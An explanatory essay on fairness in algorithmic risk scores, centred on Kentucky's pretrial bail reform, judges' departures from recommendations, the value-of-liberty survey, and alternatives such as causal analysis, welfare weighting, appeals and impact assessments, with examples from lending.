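The best evidence for Narayanan's main claim comes from Kentucky, which has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The score predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, from March 2011 a score of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high.

In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level. It also recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who could then leave jail without paying. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool, but it rose by 4 points.

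In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied the reform using an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a law with what happened after it. The reform helped white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, both groups saw similar increases in release. Over time, judges drifted back towards their old habits.

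An invented example with two counties shows how equal treatment within each county can produce a gap across the state.

| | Rural county | Urban county | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| No money bail before the law, each race | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| No money bail after the law, white | 50% | 35% | 47% |
| No money bail after the law, Black | 50% | 35% | 38% |

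*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) tries to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges could already see risk levels before the law took effect in June 2011, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants after the law, then subtracted the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Subtracting that change removes any trend that affected all defendants.

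| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| No money bail before the law, all risk levels | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 3.7 points |

Before the law, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. An auditor who tested the score on one set of past cases would have found the same error rates and calibration in May 2011 as in July, because the score hadn't changed.

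Most of the difference came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis let the response to the law vary by judge, the gap between the two effects shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. On average, judges whose caseloads had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation.

Why they responded less is unclear. Albright suggests that a recommendation lets elected judges share the blame with the legislature if someone they release commits a crime, and that judges in more racially mixed places may feel less protected by it. Another study of elected judges, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, supports the idea that politics matters. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They then returned to normal, and misconduct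 changed little.

The Kentucky estimates are limited because Albright had only a few months of data from before the law, and because the law also made some judges look at risk levels they had been ignoring. In a revised version, Albright (2025) estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the rest, that the recommendation alone made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail in cases near the high-risk line. The earlier version put this figure at 50%. The racial comparison comes from that earlier version and lacks the adjustment. The gap between the two effects is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15 points.

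Judges elsewhere have departed from their tools even more. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. When judges ignore a score, its fairness metric is almost no guide to who goes to jail.

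If Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, instead of the actual 9.3. This doesn't mean that courts should force judges to follow it, because judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from a score. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but often made exceptions for young defendants. The score rates these defendants as risky, though many people consider them less to blame.

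### How much risk justifies jail

Researchers have often compared judges with algorithms without asking how dangerous someone must be before a court should jail them. In a 2018 simulation, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing jailing. They left the choice between those benefits to judges and society.

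Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to answer the question with a survey. They started from American constitutional law, which allows detention before trial if the public's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. They read this as a condition that detention must prevent more harm than it causes:

p × harm of the crime > harm of the detention

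where p is the chance that the person would commit the crime during that time. Since the law forbids punishment before conviction, they count harm to the detainee in full.

To compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime, the researchers asked people whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. If someone chose jail, the researchers offered a longer stay, as Stevenson explains in the University of Virginia School of Law's *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*. They then asked how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary, and repeated the questions for robbery and serious assault.

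The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for a serious assault. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson add that nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had. That group's median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, jailing someone for a month prevents as much harm as it causes only if that person was certain to commit an assault during that month. In one validation study of COMPAS, the police rearrested only 2.5% of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of these people for a month to prevent one such offence, which by the survey's measure would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Arrests miss some crimes, but even if the police made an arrest for only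 one violent offence in four, the harm would be ten times the benefit.

These figures come from answers to hypothetical questions. The survey didn't cover rape or murder, which people would presumably weigh very differently, or wider harms such as public fear. A judge may also know about a specific threat, for example against a former partner, that a risk score doesn't include. Stevenson and Mayson admit that it can seem unjust to give an arrested person's welfare the same weight as that of someone that person has credibly threatened.

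The survey still shows a gap in the usual tests. A court can satisfy equalized odds while jailing too many people of every race if its threshold is far too low. There is no evidence yet that a court has raised its threshold because of the survey.

### Lowering the stakes

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between fairness metrics looks inescapable because researchers study one decision in isolation, an approach he calls formal fairness. Under his alternative, substantive fairness, researchers examine which social inequalities produce the gap between groups and how the decision makes them worse. Policymakers can then work on those inequalities or reduce the harm that a bad score does.

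Reducing the harm that follows a flag can help a lot even if the score stays the same. In the earlier example, where a COMPAS flag meant 30 extra days in jail, the average gap between Black and white defendants who didn't reoffend was 6.4 days. If a flag meant three extra days, the gap would be about 0.6 days, although the error rates would be just as unequal. A court would need to record what happens to people after a flag, which auditors of scores rarely examine. Similarly, a lender could offer a smaller loan instead of refusing the applicant.

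New Jersey almost eliminated money bail in 2017 and introduced a risk score at the same time. Its courts reported about 3,000 fewer Black people in jail in October 2018 than six years earlier. But Black people still made up more than half of the jail population, roughly the same share as before. An auditor who looked only at that share would have missed a large reduction in harm. Jail numbers had started falling before 2017, so the reform can't account for the whole decline.

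Davis and Williams (2026) go further in *The Injustice of Fairness*, proposing "algorithmic reparation", which would make repair and redress the goal instead of fairness. Both this and Green's approach are mainly arguments about what institutions should aim for, and neither has a track record in courts or banks.

### Sorting fair causes from unfair ones

Causal analysis still measures the gap between groups, but divides it by cause. An analyst draws a diagram of how group membership affects a decision, estimates the effect along each path, and asks which paths are unjust. Bohren and colleagues do a version of this when they divide a gap into direct and systemic discrimination.

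Suppose a lender's score gives 4 points for each year of steady work and 2 points for each year of credit history. On average, members of group K have 3 fewer years of steady work, because employers passed them over, and 5 fewer years of credit history, because they are younger. The gap in average scores is

(3 × 4) + (5 × 2) = 12 + 10 = 22 points

If the only unjust part of the gap comes from employers' discrimination, the lender should look for a way to close 12 points of it, perhaps by accepting rent payments as evidence of reliability. In a bail system, the analyst might trace how police patrols lead to drug arrests, which add points to the risk score. The court could then stop counting drug arrests for anyone.

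The results depend on the diagram. If banks' past refusals rather than age explain half of the missing credit history, the unjust part of the gap rises from 12 points to 17. The analyst usually needs data from outside the lender to find this out, and can rarely rule out every hidden cause.

Race is especially difficult to put in such a diagram. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that race is not a separate cause one can change while holding a person's social treatment fixed, and their objection applies here too. Researchers also define race differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a review of fairness papers in which the most common definition, race as a legally protected class, appeared in fewer than half of the papers.

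Causal methods have produced some of the best evidence about bail, including Albright's study and Arnold and colleagues' study of New York judges. But nobody appears to have shown that people did better because a court or lender adopted a rule based on which causal paths are unjust.

### Counting gains and losses

Welfare analysis adds up what a policy does for everyone it affects. The value-of-liberty survey is an example from bail. For a loan, return to the lender that earns $3,000 on a repaid loan, loses $7,000 on a default, and refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 30%. That threshold ignores the borrowers. Suppose a borrower gains $4,000 from a loan they repay and loses $5,000 from a default. If p is the chance of default, the total benefit of lending is

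(1 − p) × (3,000 + 4,000) − p × (7,000 + 5,000)

dollars, which is positive for any p below 37%. If the analyst gives borrowers' gains and losses half as much weight as the lender's, the limit is 34%. Mathematics can't determine the right weight. An economist could estimate the borrowers' gains and losses from records of what happened to them, but whoever sets the weights is making a value judgement, and a private lender would have little reason to accept less profit.

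The benefit can also vary between people with the same score. Narayanan compares two students who are both likely to drop out, one because of poor grades and the other to run a well-funded start-up. Academic counselling would help the first student much more. A college that wants to help therefore needs to predict how much counselling would benefit each student, which is a different task from predicting who will drop out.

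Better prediction isn't always the best use of the money either. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo, who showed that under certain conditions, a programme does more good by helping more people than by choosing them more accurately. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 places on a support programme, and half the people its model selects need one. For $200,000, the city could improve the model so that 55% need one, and reach 550 people in need instead of 500. Or it could buy 200 more places at $1,000 each. Even if only 40% of the next 200 people on the list need a place, the programme would reach 580 people in need. But if the same money could raise the model's rate to 60%, the programme would reach 600, and the city should improve the model instead.

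A court has a similar choice between predicting who will miss a hearing and helping people to attend. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported that a clearer summons form and text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 13–21% among people accused of low-level offences in New York City. The result may not carry over to people facing serious charges, but it is direct evidence that the city improved outcomes without needing a more accurate score.

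### Appeals, impact assessments and participation

An appeal lets the person affected challenge one decision, ideally with someone who has the power to reverse it. The institution can count how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win. In a bail system, a defendant could correct a wrong entry in a criminal record before the judge relies on the score. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons, but that requirement doesn't give applicants a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

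Narayanan gives these protections priority over bias audits because they apply to individual decisions after a system is in use. They are also expensive. He writes that vendors often promise full automation, then point to the fine print about human review when something goes wrong.

Appeals can help better-off people the most. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, L and M, and group L is better off. If 30% of them appeal in group L and 10% in group M, and half of the appeals succeed, the lender corrects 150 mistakes in group L and 50 in group M. The lender should therefore use successful appeals to find faults in its general rule, and then reconsider people who never appealed.

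An impact assessment examines a system before anyone uses it. An agency or outside reviewer writes down the system's purpose, the people it could harm, the alternatives, and how people can contest its decisions. Canada's federal government requires an assessment for many automated decisions and stronger safeguards for systems with a greater potential impact. In Kentucky, reviewers could have considered how judges in different counties were likely to respond to the law. But nobody knew the answer in advance, so the state would also have had to track bail by county and race after the law took effect. Evidence is lacking that impact assessments improve people's outcomes, and an agency that assesses its own project has an incentive to judge it favorably.

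People affected by a system can also help decide what it should do. A bail board might include former detainees and victims of crime, and a lender might consult people it has refused. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people discover their priorities only by choosing between concrete policies and can't rank their values in the abstract. If that's right, asking residents to weigh liberty against safety will achieve little. It would be better to show them two bail policies, with how many people each would jail and how many crimes each would probably prevent.

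Consultation can be meaningless if the organisers are free to ignore the answer. Amsterdam continued with Smart Check for more than a year after its advisory council objected, and stopped only when its own pilot went badly. Stopping spared people a bad algorithm, but the process was still unfair because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it hadn't corrected.

### Who enforces a broad review

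A regulator can check a ratio in an afternoon, but reviewing a whole institution requires access to its staff and records, several kinds of expertise and some agreement about what counts as failure. New York City has struggled to enforce even Local Law 144, which requires little more than a set of ratios. The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for high-risk systems, and Narayanan leaves open whether it will work or lead to "compliance theater".

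A regulator could make parts of a broad review enforceable by asking for specific facts. It could require a court to publish release rates by county, race and risk level, and how often judges departed from the recommendation. It could require a lender to report how many refused applicants appealed and how many won. An institution with a large gap would have to explain it, but no particular number would count as a pass. Someone would also need the power to reject poor explanations.

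Banks (2026) warns that the US Supreme Court's colour-blind reading of the equal protection clause could invalidate laws that require, or even permit, a response to unequal outcomes from AI. Measures that apply to everyone, such as court reminders and a right of appeal, are probably safer legally than separate thresholds for each race.
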